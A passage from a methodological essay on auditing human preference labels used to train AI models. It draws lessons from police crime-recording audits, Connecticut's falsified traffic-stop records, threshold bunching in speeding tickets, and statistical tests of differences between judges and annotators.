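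The test labels have the same weakness, since they come from the same project. If workers chose the longer of two equally good replies 60 percent of the time, a model that had learned to prefer longer replies would match 60 percent of those test labels, while an unbiased model would match only 50 percent. Removing this preference could therefore improve the model but lower its measured accuracy. A single overall accuracy figure also would not reveal the uneven refusals that Chehbouni and colleagues found after training on this dataset.

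To measure how a shared labelling habit affects a trained model, a developer would need a second set of labels for the same replies, made under conditions that remove the habit. The developer could then train one model on each set and compare how the models behave.

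## Checking records against a second judgement or a second source

Labelling a whole dataset twice is expensive, but relabelling a sample may be enough to show how good the labels are. Police inspectors in England and Wales check crime records this way, through a re-recording audit. They take a sample of the public's reports, decide independently which crimes the police should have recorded under the rules in force at the time, and compare their decisions with the police records. Another method, record linkage, matches two separately produced records of the same events to find what is missing or false in either. Researchers in Connecticut used it to look for traffic stops that never happened.

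### How inspectors decide a crime again

HMIC's *Crime-recording* (2014) describes the national police inspectorate's audit of all 43 police forces in England and Wales. The audit's results depended heavily on where its sample came from. When someone phones the police, the call handler opens an incident record with a code for what the caller describes, and an officer or call handler later closes it with another code. If a caller reports a burglary and the police wrongly close the incident as "suspicious", an auditor who samples only incidents closed as crimes will miss that call.

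HMIC therefore sampled by opening code. It used incidents from the 12 months to October 2013, before it had announced the inspection, so officers couldn't have tidied up their recording for the auditors. The auditors then worked through these steps:

1. They sorted the incidents into violence, sexual offences, robbery, burglary, criminal damage and other crimes, leaving out fraud.
2. They drew extra records from the rarer types. Robbery and sexual offences each make up only about 2 percent of recorded crime, so a proportional sample would have contained too few of them.
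3. They read the records and listened to the original calls, some of which lasted more than 45 minutes.
4. They decided which crimes the force should have recorded under the Home Office Counting Rules. For a crime against an identified victim, the rules ask whether the reported circumstances probably amount to a crime, with no credible evidence to the contrary.
5. They checked whether the force had recorded those crimes, how quickly, and in which category.

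All the auditors took a three-day course on the rules, and an expert from outside the team reviewed their results. Forces could also challenge a decision. If the two sides couldn't agree, a senior HMIC official consulted the national crime registrar and made the final ruling.

The recording rate is the number of crimes the police recorded divided by the number they should have recorded. Because the auditors drew extra records from rare types of crime, they had to weight the results. Suppose they find 500 violent crimes, of which the police recorded 67 percent, and 500 other crimes, of which they recorded 84 percent. The plain average is 75.5 percent. But if violence makes up 17 percent of all crime, the weighted rate is 81 percent (0.17 × 67 + 0.83 × 84).

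### A fifth of reported crime missing

In 2014, the police recorded 81 percent of the crimes that people reported to them, plus or minus 2 points. They failed to record 26 percent of reported sexual offences and 33 percent of reported violent crimes. In total, more than 800,000 reported crimes a year were missing from the official figures.

Auditors reviewed 10,267 reports of crime, but the national recording rate of 81 percent is based only on the 7,996 that came through control rooms and crime-recording centres. Reports made at a front desk, to an officer on patrol or to a specialist unit were harder to sample. A smaller check suggested that forces recorded these less reliably, so the national rate may be too high.

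The inspectors also examined 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and found 664 of them, about a fifth, to be wrong. These included more than 200 reports of rape. Doubt about whether a crime took place isn't a valid reason to cancel the record, so unclear cases have to stay open. The one-fifth figure applies only to rape, violence and robbery, the three types of crime the inspectors selected.

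The reasons for these mistakes were harder to establish. HMIC mainly blamed poor supervision and poor knowledge of the rules. It also looked for dishonest manipulation under pressure from performance targets and found relatively little hard evidence, although several forces admitted that chasing targets had distorted their recording in the past. Replaying a call can show that an officer should have recorded an assault, but not whether the officer misunderstood the rules, was too busy or wanted a lower crime figure.

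### From 80.5 to 94.8 percent

The inspectorate has repeated the audit several times since. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, published under the inspectorate's current name, gives these recording rates:

| Audit period | All crime | Violent crime | Sexual offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| 2016–20 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| 2021–22 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
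| 2023–25 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 95.9% |

Part of the latest rise comes from a change in the rules. Suppose a woman reports that her former partner has been harassing her and has also broken her window. Since May 2023, the police have usually had to record only the harassment. A force that did so would have recorded one crime out of two under the old rules but one out of one under the new ones, so its score doubles without any change in what it records.

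HMICFRS accepts that this prevents a direct comparison but attributes much of the increase to better recording. The table mostly supports that explanation, since 12.4 of the 14.3 points gained since 2014 came before the change.

Police recording is still much weaker for some kinds of report than it is overall. Individual forces recorded between 86.4 and 98.1 percent of crime in the audits from 2021 to 2025, and the rate for crimes linked to domestic abuse was 89.9 percent. Police must also make a special record of any unconfirmed rape report, and they did so correctly in only 69.4 percent of cases.

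The lowest recording rate, 51.9 percent, was for crimes in incidents that the police had closed as antisocial behaviour towards a particular person. Half of the missing crimes were harassment. In 2014, HMIC had largely left antisocial behaviour out of its main sample, after estimating from earlier data that only about 3 percent of such incidents should have been recorded as crimes. That estimate is a share of incidents, while the 51.9 percent is a share of crimes and comes from a targeted check rather than a representative sample.

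The audits may also have created a new kind of error. In 2014, HMIC didn't look for incidents that police had wrongly recorded as crimes, because it had found no such cases in almost 3,000 incidents from eight forces. Between 2021 and 2025, auditors found that 379 of 16,257 recorded crimes, or 2.3 percent, had been wrongly recorded. HMICFRS found that this often happened in forces trying to improve their recording, and that officers sometimes recorded crimes "on a just-in-case basis". This looks like reactivity, since a force that expects inspectors to count its missing crimes has good reason to record doubtful ones. An audit of preference labels could have the same effect if it counted only the good labels that reviewers had rejected, because the easiest way to improve the score would be to accept every label.

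The estimate of how many crimes are missing from the records accounts for both kinds of error. Police recorded 5,309,536 crimes in the year to March 2025. Removing 2.3 percent leaves about 5.19 million genuine crimes. If these are 94.8 percent of the crimes police should have recorded, the full number is about 5.47 million, and roughly 285,000 are missing.

### Judging preference labels again

A developer could audit preference labels in much the same way:

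1. List every pair of replies that the software showed to an annotator, including pairs that annotators skipped, reviewers rejected or the developer later discarded.
2. Draw a random sample, with extra pairs from small but important groups, such as labels that a reviewer changed. Weight the results to match the full list.
3. Restore what the annotator saw, including the replies, their order, the form and the edition of the guideline.
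4. Have trained assessors judge each pair under that guideline without seeing the original label or the reviewer's decision.
5. Have a fresh panel of people who have never read the guideline judge the same pairs. Ask them the question that the labels are supposed to answer, such as which reply a user would find more useful.
6. Let annotators and the vendor challenge the assessors' decisions, and publish how many decisions change.

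Like the police's opening codes, a list of every pair shown to annotators gives auditors something to compare the final records against. Suppose annotators saw 10,000 pairs, each with a clear answer under the guideline, and 8,500 of them are in the training file with a label. If 7,650 of those labels are correct, an audit of the file will show 90 percent accuracy. But only 76.5 percent of the pairs that annotators saw are in the file with a correct label. The 1,500 missing pairs may have been unusually difficult, or one strict reviewer may have thrown many of them out. Song and colleagues' search for faulty records in Anthropic's dataset couldn't have detected such losses, because it started from the published file.

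Blind judging matters because an assessor who knows the original answer may be more likely to agree with it, especially on close calls. Blinding is hard to arrange for police records, since the evidence comes from the same files as the force's decision. With a stored pair of replies, the developer only has to hide the field that records the original choice.

The assessors will make mistakes too. If 90 percent of the labels are correct and the assessors are right 95 percent of the time, they will agree with the labels only 86 percent of the time, provided the two sets of mistakes are unrelated (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05). Having other assessors judge some pairs again would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the audit. Letting annotators challenge decisions also helps, because otherwise a checker's mistake can count against them, as it could at the Indian annotation centres.

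### How many labels to check

For a simple random sample, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of labels that the assessors find correct and n is the number they check. If they check 1,000 labels and find 90 percent correct, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.019. The developer can report 90 percent, plus or minus 1.9 points. If it repeated the audit many times with new samples, about 95 percent of the ranges it calculated would contain the true rate.

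The size of the full dataset hardly affects the precision of an estimate unless the sample is a large part of the dataset. A sample of 1,000 labels gives nearly as precise an estimate for a million records as for 50,000. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. Comparing two rates also takes more labels than estimating one. If a developer checks 1,000 labels from each of two guideline editions and finds accuracy of about 90 percent in both, the margin of error for the difference is about 2.6 points, so a drop from 91 to 89 percent could easily be due to chance.

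Estimating each annotator's accuracy takes even more labels. If accuracy is around 90 percent, the developer needs about 139 labels from each person to estimate it to within 5 points, or 6,950 for a workforce of 50. At five minutes a label, that is about 580 hours of work. HMIC had the same problem in 2014. It could give a reliable rate for the country but not for each police force, and it had to collect much larger samples in the next round of audits to give rates by force.

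The formula also assumes that mistakes are unrelated, but annotators tend to repeat their own mistakes. Suppose the 1,000 labels consist of 20 from each of 50 annotators, and errors by the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The sample then contains about as much information as 513 independent labels (1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.05)), and the margin grows from 1.9 to 2.6 points. Drawing extra labels from rare groups also usually widens the margin for the overall rate. HMIC planned for about 6,000 crimes, and a simple random sample of that size would have given a margin of about 1 point instead of 2.

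These margins do not account for mistakes that the assessors share. If they all misread the same line of the guideline, a larger sample will make the wrong figure look more precise.

### When the guideline is at fault

Assessors who apply a bad rule correctly will approve every label that follows it. The police audits have the same limit. If a passer-by sees a stranger being punched and the police can't trace the victim, the counting rules may require them to log an incident without recording a crime. An auditor would mark this as correct, even if nobody doubts that the assault happened.

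For preference labels, the fresh panel is meant to catch flaws in the guideline itself. Suppose the guideline is to choose the more detailed reply. The trained assessors confirm that 95 percent of the labels follow it, but the panel, asked which reply would be more useful, agrees with only 62 percent. The annotators have largely followed the guideline, but it seems to be the wrong one for identifying useful replies. Averaging the two results to 78.5 percent would hide this problem.

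Even a good guideline wouldn't bring the panel's agreement to 100 percent, because people have different tastes. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another only 72.6 percent of the time. If two members of the panel agree about as often, then 72 percent agreement between the panel and the labels would be about as good as anyone could expect, and 62 percent would need an explanation. Looking at individual pairs would help to find one:

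| | Panel agrees with the label | Panel disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Label follows the guideline | No sign of a problem | The guideline may be wrong, or tastes may differ |
| Label breaks the guideline | The annotator may have corrected for a bad rule | Probably a mistake |

If most pairs in the top right cell have a long winner and a short loser, the developer has good reason to suspect the instruction about detail.

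The annotator's role, in Coyne's terms, determines how much a disagreement matters. A developer that openly wants its own judgement applied to more cases may accept 62 percent, as long as it doesn't describe the labels as users' preferences. The panel can also miss the same factual errors as the annotators and assessors, so someone has to look up any answer that can be checked.

### Traffic stops that the courts had never heard of

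Some false records describe events that never took place, so a second assessor has nothing to judge. In 2018, the Connecticut State Police found that four troopers had falsified records of traffic stops. According to CT Mirror, they had made up hundreds of tickets to get better assignments, pay increases, promotions and specialty vehicles. The false records made the troopers look busier than they were.

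After Hearst Connecticut Media reported the case, researchers at the Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project looked for others. The project collects data on the race and ethnicity of drivers whom police stop. The researchers compared more than 800,000 infractions that 1,301 troopers had submitted between 2014 and 2021 with the records of the Centralized Infractions Bureau, the court office that handles tickets. They counted a ticket as overreported if it appeared only in the project's database, and as underreported if it appeared only in the court records.

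In June 2023, the researchers said they could not corroborate 25,966 of the reported stops, about 3 percent of the total, and that the number of false records could exceed 58,000. They found significant discrepancies in the records of 311 troopers, then narrowed the list to the 130 whose discrepancies were most serious.

Overreported tickets were more likely to involve white, non-Hispanic drivers, while underreported ones were more likely to involve Black or Hispanic drivers. In a simplified example, police stop 1,000 drivers, 300 of whom are Black or Hispanic. If troopers add 100 invented stops of white drivers and leave out 50 real stops of Black or Hispanic drivers, the database will show 250 Black or Hispanic drivers out of 1,050, or about 24 percent instead of 30. Any racial disparity in whom police stop will then look smaller than it is.

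### Were the troopers lying?

The governor then appointed Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor, to lead an investigation into the officers' intent. According to CT Examiner's *Report Largely Clears State Police of Falsifying Traffic Stop Data* (2024), her team's February 2024 report concluded that 74 of the 81 active officers the audit had identified probably hadn't engaged in intentional misconduct. The other seven, six troopers and a constable, may have falsified records on purpose. The team found no evidence that anyone had set out to distort the racial data.

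Daly's team mostly blamed carelessness, poor training and faulty equipment. Dispatchers made mistakes, and mobile terminals and ticket printers lost their connections. An honest officer might therefore appear on such a list. For example, the database lacked 224 infractions under the badge number of Andrew Matthews, a former trooper who became the police union's general counsel. Matthews said his old vehicle had no electronic equipment, so he wrote many tickets by hand and gave the details to dispatchers, who may not have entered them.

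The investigation also had weaknesses, because it relied on the State Police to reconcile the disputed records and didn't examine whether officers had deliberately left stops out of the database. GovTech reported that investigators also had limited ability to assess retired troopers. The governor's spokeswoman replied that the law firm had worked independently and had not simply taken the police at their word. By June 2024, the State Police's own review had added seven troopers and two constables to the seven officers under investigation, according to *Commissioner Higgins Provides Update on Investigation Into Racial Profiling Data* (2024), a statement from DESPP, the department that runs the force.

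Union officials called the original audit "rushed" and "sloppy" and saw Daly's findings as vindication. Ken Barone, one of the audit's co-authors, replied that it was never meant to establish intent. He seems right, since the audit only compared two sets of records, and the reasons for the mismatches were left to the later investigation. An unmatched record may still be wrong even if the officer is cleared of lying. Anyone using the database to study racial profiling would have to deal with that record, whether a trooper invented it or a dispatcher typed the wrong number.

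A match between the two systems can't prove that a record is accurate either. If a trooper stopped a Hispanic driver, issued a real ticket and recorded the driver as white, the ticket would still appear in both.

### Linking labels to other logs

Vendors and developers often have several records of the same label. The software may log when a pair appeared and when the annotator submitted a choice, while other systems record payments and reviewers' changes. To link these records, the developer should give each pair an identification number when an annotator first sees it, before anyone knows whether the label will be kept. Connecticut's DESPP lists a similar change, ticket numbers for all infractions, among the improvements to the police's record system. This should make future matching much easier.

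The developer can then look for records that don't fit together, but each kind of mismatch has more than one possible cause:

| Mismatch | Possible innocent cause | Possible misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| A label for a pair that the software never displayed | The display log lost an entry | A script submitted the label |
| A choice between two long replies after five seconds | The page reloaded and restarted the clock | The annotator didn't read them |
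| A payment with no label in the file | The developer filtered out the label later | The vendor billed for work that nobody did |
| A final label that differs from the first, with no review entry | The annotator corrected a slip | Someone changed the label to improve an agreement rate |

Even rare technical faults can produce many mismatches. If the display log loses 1 percent of its entries, then 8,000 honest labels out of 800,000 will have no matching entry. The developer should therefore estimate the normal fault rate before accusing anyone, perhaps by having its own staff label some test pairs and counting how many fail to match. An annotator with a far higher rate than colleagues using the same software should be investigated, but may just have a bad internet connection.

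Linking two sets of records works only if they were created separately. The Connecticut courts kept their records for their own purposes, so a trooper who typed an invented stop into the police system didn't create a matching ticket in the court records. A vendor's payment log may be less useful, because if the vendor generates it automatically from the finished labels, every invented label will have a matching payment.

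Linked logs also can't show whether the annotator made a good choice. Someone may have a pair open for three minutes and misunderstand it, or not be reading it at all. The developer could combine the two methods by having blind assessors judge a sample of matched labels and a sample of unmatched ones. If both groups are equally accurate, the mismatches probably come mostly from poor logging. If the unmatched labels are right only half the time, they are no more accurate than random guesses.

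Before deleting anything, the developer should check how the unmatched labels affect the overall result, much as the Connecticut researchers looked at race. Suppose 9,400 of 10,000 labels match the display log, and annotators chose the longer reply in 55 percent of those and in 90 percent of the 600 that don't match. Across the full file, they chose the longer reply 57.1 percent of the time, so the unmatched 6 percent of labels raised the apparent preference for length by about 2 points.

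## Tests for thresholds, sudden breaks and differences between annotators

Relabelling requires new judges, and record linkage requires a second set of records. A developer with neither can still search its existing labels for suspicious patterns. A stable relationship may suddenly change, records may cluster just on the convenient side of a threshold, or annotators may differ by more than chance would explain.

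### The $49 thefts in Washington

In 1971, Patrick Collins, a reporter for the *Washington Daily News*, examined police records of thefts in the US capital. He found several thefts that the police had valued at roughly $49, just below the $50 threshold for inclusion in the FBI's crime index. In some cases, an insurer had paid the victim several hundred dollars more. The police replied that stolen goods are hard to value and that there had always been errors.

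Seidman and Couzens wanted to know whether the errors had become more common. Revaluing a year's stolen property was too big a job, so they looked for a break in the monthly totals. They tested August 1969 because Jerry Wilson (not the Orlando Wilson who reformed Chicago's police) became chief that month. He reportedly threatened to replace commanders who failed to reduce crime in their areas.

Inflation should slowly raise the share of thefts worth $50 or more. It rose in other large cities, and in Washington until 1969, but Washington's share fell sharply in 1970. To examine this more closely, Seidman and Couzens fitted a straight line to 48 months of seasonally adjusted figures:

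small thefts = A + B × large thefts + error

| Period | A | B | Variation explained | Durbin–Watson statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1967 to August 1969 | 421.6 | 1.242 | 81% | 1.18 |
| September 1969 to June 1971 | 1,583.6 | 0.306 | 8.5% | 0.74 |
| All 48 months | 768.7 | 1.040 | 31% | 0.21 |

Under the old chief, a month with 100 more large thefts than another typically had about 124 more small ones. Under Wilson, it had about 31 more, and the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. In the first half of 1971, the police recorded an average of 634 large thefts a month. At that level, the line fitted to the old chief's months predicts about 1,209 small thefts, and the line fitted to Wilson's predicts about 1,778.

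The Chow test checks whether two separate lines fit so much better than one that chance is an unlikely explanation:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

S is the sum of the squared errors around the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the two separate lines. Each line has k = 2 unknowns (A and B), and n is the number of months, 48, so the test has 2 and 44 degrees of freedom. If nothing had changed, F would usually be close to 1 and would exceed about 5 only once in a hundred tries. Seidman and Couzens got 86.35, so the single line left almost five times as much squared error as the two separate lines.

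Their Durbin–Watson statistics were much lower than 2, which they admitted was "unacceptable". A value close to 2 would mean that one month's error doesn't help to predict the next month's. When errors carry over from month to month, 48 months of data contain less information than 48 independent observations, so the F value of 86.35 is too high and overstates how certain the break is. The break is probably still real, because it is large and easy to see on a graph.

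### The police explanation

The police offered another explanation. Officers at the stations used to write many petty thefts, especially those of $5 or less, in a complaint book alongside dog bites and other minor matters, and the thefts entered there never reached the central records. Wilson ordered an end to the books in November 1969. The number of small thefts on record would have risen after that even if officers valued property as before.

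Seidman and Couzens tested this by removing all thefts under $5. The remaining small thefts followed almost the same monthly pattern as before, with a correlation of 0.989, and their relationship with large thefts still changed, though perhaps a little later. The complaint books are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but they can't be fully ruled out because they may also have contained some thefts worth more than $5.

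An outside audit by the consulting firm Ernst & Ernst began with July 1969, so it covered almost no records from before Wilson. The auditors sampled 440 thefts that the police had valued at between $35 and $65. The share below $50 rose from 41 percent in the first year to 54 and then 64 percent. The auditors found 74 errors, of which 64 made the theft look less serious and nine more serious. After they corrected the errors, the steady rise disappeared. Ordinary carelessness should produce a more even split, so the audit supports the suspicion of undervaluation, but not the claim that it began with Wilson.

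The same method worked less well in Philadelphia. The city's figures also changed abruptly in 1970, but the city had computerised its records, the state had introduced new reporting rules, and a new police chief arrived soon afterwards. Seidman and Couzens could not tell which of these had affected the figures. They also warned that the test misses any change that affects both series equally and any faking that continues at the same rate throughout.

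### Looking for breaks in feedback data

A developer can test for a sudden break at the date a new guideline or bonus rule was introduced. The test also needs two series that would normally move together, where the new rule gives people a reason to change only one.

Suppose red-team attackers rate their own success from 0 to 4, and 1,000 attacks a week usually produce about 100 ratings of 2 and 80 ratings of 3. The developer introduces a bonus for every attack rated 3 or higher. Afterwards, 1,000 attacks produce 40 ratings of 2 and 140 of 3. The combined total is still 180, which suggests that attackers are rounding up, though they may also have learned to push half-successful attacks further. The developer can test these explanations by having someone rate conversations from both periods again without knowing which period each came from.

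The test needs the time and annotator number for each label, and the date of every change to the guideline, pay rule, form and model. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends putting the effective date in a guideline's title and file name. Missing history is hard to recover. Several rules for *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of medical terms, changed during the project. For example, annotators at first did not label "brain" as an anatomical location but later did. The project kept only the final, merged version of its training labels, so it could not formally compare the two annotators.

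Many innocent changes can also cause a break, such as a new model that writes longer replies, new staff at a vendor, or even a helpful software feature. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that showing people an AI model's suggested labels moved their answers towards the model's. Testing many dates for a break also creates false alarms. An analyst who tests 50 weeks in which nothing happened, using the usual 5 percent cutoff, should expect two or three apparent breaks.

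No one seems to have published a test of this kind on preference labels. The closest example is *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical contrasts in research papers. One annotator marked 5.6 percent of the examples from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. The researchers also hid 80 repeated items among the others. The annotator gave the same label to 67 of them, and only two changed to "annoying", too few to show whether the annotator's standard had shifted. Because the items appeared in random order, the jump affected the overall rate more than comparisons between types of text.

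*Minority Reports* (2025), a study of image labelling, tracked how often annotators disagreed with the majority each hour and calculated a Durbin–Watson statistic for each person. A developer could do the same before running a break test, because a high F value is less reliable evidence of a break when an annotator's errors come in streaks.

### Speeding tickets at nine miles over the limit

A threshold's effect can show in the data even if nobody knows when people began to work around it. In Florida, a ticket for driving 10 miles per hour over the speed limit costs about $75 more than one for driving 9 over. Highway patrol officers usually know the driver's speed but can write a lower one on the ticket. In *A Few Bad Apples?* (2018), Goncalves and Mello studied 1,142,628 tickets that 1,591 officers wrote between 2005 and 2015. In their summary for Econofact, *What Drives Racial Differences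 in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), they report that more than 30 percent of tickets were for exactly 9 over and less than 1 percent were for 8 or 10.

A heap like this is called bunching. Measuring it requires a counterfactual distribution, meaning an estimate of what the records would look like if nobody had responded to the threshold. Tax researchers usually estimate one from records further from the threshold. Goncalves and Mello instead used tickets from the one-third of officers who wrote fewer than 2 percent of their tickets at 9 mph over the limit. These strict officers apparently recorded the speeds they saw, so their tickets could show how fast drivers were actually going.

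Comparing strict and lenient officers works only if they stop similar drivers. Among stops at the same place and time, drivers' characteristics did not predict which kind of officer they met, and strict officers wrote about as many tickets as lenient ones. Strict officers' tickets also lack the heap at 9 over the limit, which helps to rule out the idea that drivers simply choose that speed.

Goncalves and Mello then estimated whether each lenient officer gave white drivers more breaks than Black and Hispanic drivers:

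officer's gap = (white share − minority share) − (the same difference for strict officers)

Suppose an officer writes 50 percent of white drivers' tickets and 40 percent of minority drivers' tickets at exactly 9 mph over the limit, while for strict officers the figures are 2 and 1 percent. The officer's gap is 9 points, which is the officer's 10-point difference minus the strict officers' 1-point difference. The real calculation also adjusts for the time, the place and the driver. On average, lenient officers were about 6 percentage points more likely to give a break to a white driver than to a minority driver.

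Officers' gaps had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, while the average sampling error was 1.4 points, so most of the variation was probably real. After allowing for this error, the 2018 draft estimated that 41 percent of officers discriminated against minority drivers. The published version, Goncalves and Mello (2021), estimates 42 percent.

The draft also tested whether a police department could spot these officers from their first 100 tickets. The early check flagged 398 officers, but 32 percent of them did not show significant discrimination over their full record. It also missed more than half of the officers whom the full record identified. Requiring much stronger evidence lowered that share of wrongly flagged officers only to 28 percent, which suggests that some officers changed their behaviour. Goncalves and Mello thought the check could help choose officers for training but advised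 against using it to discipline them. A vendor that removes annotators based on their first 100 labels could make similar mistakes.

### Waiting for the clock

Annotators often face thresholds too, such as a minimum time per task or a quality score they need to keep their access to work. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers, who reported that minimum response times often make them wait and do other things until they reach the minimum. This is a reason to expect bunching, but it doesn't show how common bunching is. There seems to be no published bunching test on annotators' times or scores.

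A developer could fairly easily test whether annotators wait to meet a minimum time. Suppose it introduces a minimum of 60 seconds per label, and the share of labels that take between 60 and 64 seconds rises from 4 percent to 13 percent. Among 10,000 new labels, that is 1,300 instead of the expected 400. If the tasks and the workforce stayed the same, most of the extra 900 probably came from people who had finished earlier and waited.

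A label can be accurate even if the annotator waited before submitting it, since a fast reader may have made a careful choice in 40 seconds. If blind assessors find the labels in the heap as accurate as those that took longer, the rule has mainly wasted people's time.

A threshold test needs unrounded start and submission times, the threshold that applied at the time, and records of rejected work and removed annotators. If the data leave out removed annotators, a cutoff of 85 percent will leave a gap below 85 even if nobody has manipulated a score. Scores can also cluster because only certain values are possible. With 20 test items, an annotator can score 80, 85 or 90 percent but nothing in between.

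People also like round numbers. Florida's tickets had smaller heaps at multiples of five, which Goncalves and Mello attribute to officers estimating speeds without a radar gun. These heaps were absent from tickets that recorded the use of radar. Someone rating replies from 0 to 100 may likewise choose 50 or 75 because it is convenient.

### When cases arrive at random

If one judge jails more people than another, the first may be harsher or may have received more serious cases. Random assignment makes the second explanation unlikely once each judge has enough cases. *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?* (Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2012) used random assignment to study 34,227 felony cases before 70 judges in Cook County, Illinois, where a computer chose the judge.

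The researchers first checked that cases were randomly assigned to judges. One of them spent several days watching court clerks enter the case numbers. They also created 1,000 artificial datasets by replacing each defendant's characteristics with those of a randomly chosen defendant from the same month. The real differences between judges in the race and sex of their defendants were well within the range found in the artificial datasets.

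They then did the same with the outcomes, drawing each replacement from the same month and race. This showed how much the gap between Black and white defendants would vary between judges if race affected every judge's decisions equally. The real variation was larger. The racial gap in jailing was 18 percentage points larger for a judge at the 90th percentile than for one at the 10th. The same comparison for sentence length showed a difference of 10 months, but that could have been chance.

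The simulations were necessary because the standard test too often reported significant differences when Abrams and colleagues ran it on 1,000 datasets in which the judges did not differ. Each judge had few cases in any one month and the outcomes were yes or no, and the standard formula is poorly suited to both conditions. Annotation data often have the same features.

### How different are 200 annotators?

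Suppose 200 annotators each judge 100 pairs, which the software sends to them at random. Overall, they choose the longer reply half the time. If they all had the same standard, their individual rates would still vary, with a standard deviation of:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

If the observed standard deviation is 0.12, the true spread is what remains after subtracting the variance due to chance:

√(0.12² − 0.05²) = √0.0119 = 0.109

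If the true rates follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the annotators would choose the longer reply between 39 and 61 percent of the time in the long run. Which annotators the software happened to select would then have a real effect on the dataset.

Judging one annotator from these figures takes more care. If someone chose the longer reply in 62 of 100 pairs, chance probably raised the count. The true variance is about 83 percent of the observed variance (0.0119 / 0.0144), so the best estimate of this person's long-run rate is about 60 percent. A 5 percent significance cutoff would also flag about ten of the 200 annotators even if they all applied the same standard.

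There may be no natural threshold separating good annotators from bad ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* plotted annotators by how inconsistent they seemed and found that their scores varied continuously rather than forming separate groups. However, the measure also counts some real differences between prompts as inconsistency.

The test requires the annotator's ID, the pair's ID, the time, the routing rule and a record of skipped pairs. If nurses get the medical questions, or some people skip every difficult pair, annotators' labels will differ for reasons unrelated to their standards. Related tasks can also make the spread look larger. Suppose each annotator's 100 pairs come from 20 conversations of five pairs each, and choices within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2. The variance due to chance is then 1.8 times as large as it would be with independent choices (1 +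 4 × 0.2), and the estimate of the true spread falls from 0.109 to about 0.099.

Nobody seems to have published this full design for preference labels, but related tests have found differences between annotators. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) studied the explanations that annotators wrote for their labels. The researchers kept the answers to each item and randomly shuffled the annotators' names 5,000 times. In one dataset, the differences between annotators were about six times as large as the average after shuffling, although most individual differences were small.

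In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators scored the output of eight systems on the same 290 items, and their average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Since they scored the same material, the differences must come from the annotators. They also disagreed about which systems were better. The eight systems differed significantly when the analysis covered only these three people, but not when it treated them as a sample of possible annotators. Three other annotators might therefore have ranked a different system first.

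A developer can also measure how the spread between annotators changes under a new guideline. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, Anderson, Kling and Stith estimated that the average sentences of two typical US federal judges differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months, before national sentencing guidelines took effect. According to Abrams and colleagues, the study found that guidelines reduce this variation, but not substantially.

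### Equal rates can hide disagreement

Two annotators who each choose the longer reply half the time may agree on every pair or on none. Fischman, in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, makes this point about judges and works out what their rates can show. If two judges decide for one side in shares p and q of the same cases, the share d on which they disagree must satisfy:

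|p − q| ≤ d ≤ the smaller of (p + q) and (2 − p − q)

In the US Supreme Court's terms from 2000 to 2009, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 percent of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62 percent. These rates imply only that they disagreed in between 33 and 91 percent of cases. Likewise, a spread of 0.109 between annotators measures only the disagreement that affects their overall rates.

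Evidence from a later stage of the process can raise the minimum estimate of disagreement. *Judicial Errors* used the several stages of Canadian refugee appeals to show that decision-makers would disagree on at least 17 percent of cases, up from the minimum of about 7 percent that existing methods had given. Developers could more simply send the same pairs to several annotators and count how often they disagree.

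Reducing disagreement between annotators can make their labels less accurate. Fischman imagines two judges who get every case wrong in exactly the same way. Adding a third judge who gets every case right would make the court less consistent but more accurate. With three annotators like these judges, a vendor that looked only for outliers would remove the accurate one.

Tests of differences between annotators also miss habits that all the annotators share. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people preferred the higher-quality output in 66.9 percent of comparisons. Leaving out each annotator in turn gave figures between 66.1 and 67.5 percent, so the result did not depend on any one person. But the better outputs were usually longer, so the researchers rewrote the weaker outputs in 300 comparisons to reverse which output was longer, and asked returning annotators to judge the new versions. The researchers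 estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the better outputs' advantage over chance. This assumes that extra length helps a good output as much as shortness hurts it, and some of the added length may have been useful detail.

### Finding invented answers

Survey organisations have long had to watch for interviewers who fill in questionnaires themselves instead of talking to people. They commonly use several checks:

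- Contact some of the supposed respondents again, ask whether the interview took place and repeat a few questions.
- Look for interviewers whose results vary too little or rarely include answers that lead to extra questions.
- Search for interviews with almost identical answers.
- Check times and locations for impossible schedules, such as two interviews at once.

An annotator is both the interviewer and the respondent, so a developer can't check the work by calling a separate respondent and has to rely on repeated pairs instead. If the software also shows the two replies in random order, an honest annotator should choose the first one about half the time. Someone who chose it in 70 of 100 pairs would be four standard deviations above the expected 50.

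Searching for near-identical answers is harder when annotators have only two options. If annotators usually agree on 73 percent of comparisons, two people who match on 98 of the same 100 deserve a closer look. But 200 annotators form 19,900 pairs, so a level of agreement that occurs by chance in one pair in 1,000 would still appear in about 20 of them. Matching wrong answers on test items are stronger evidence than matching right ones, because careful people should often agree on the right answer. But two annotators may also give the same wrong answer because both misread an unclear instruction.

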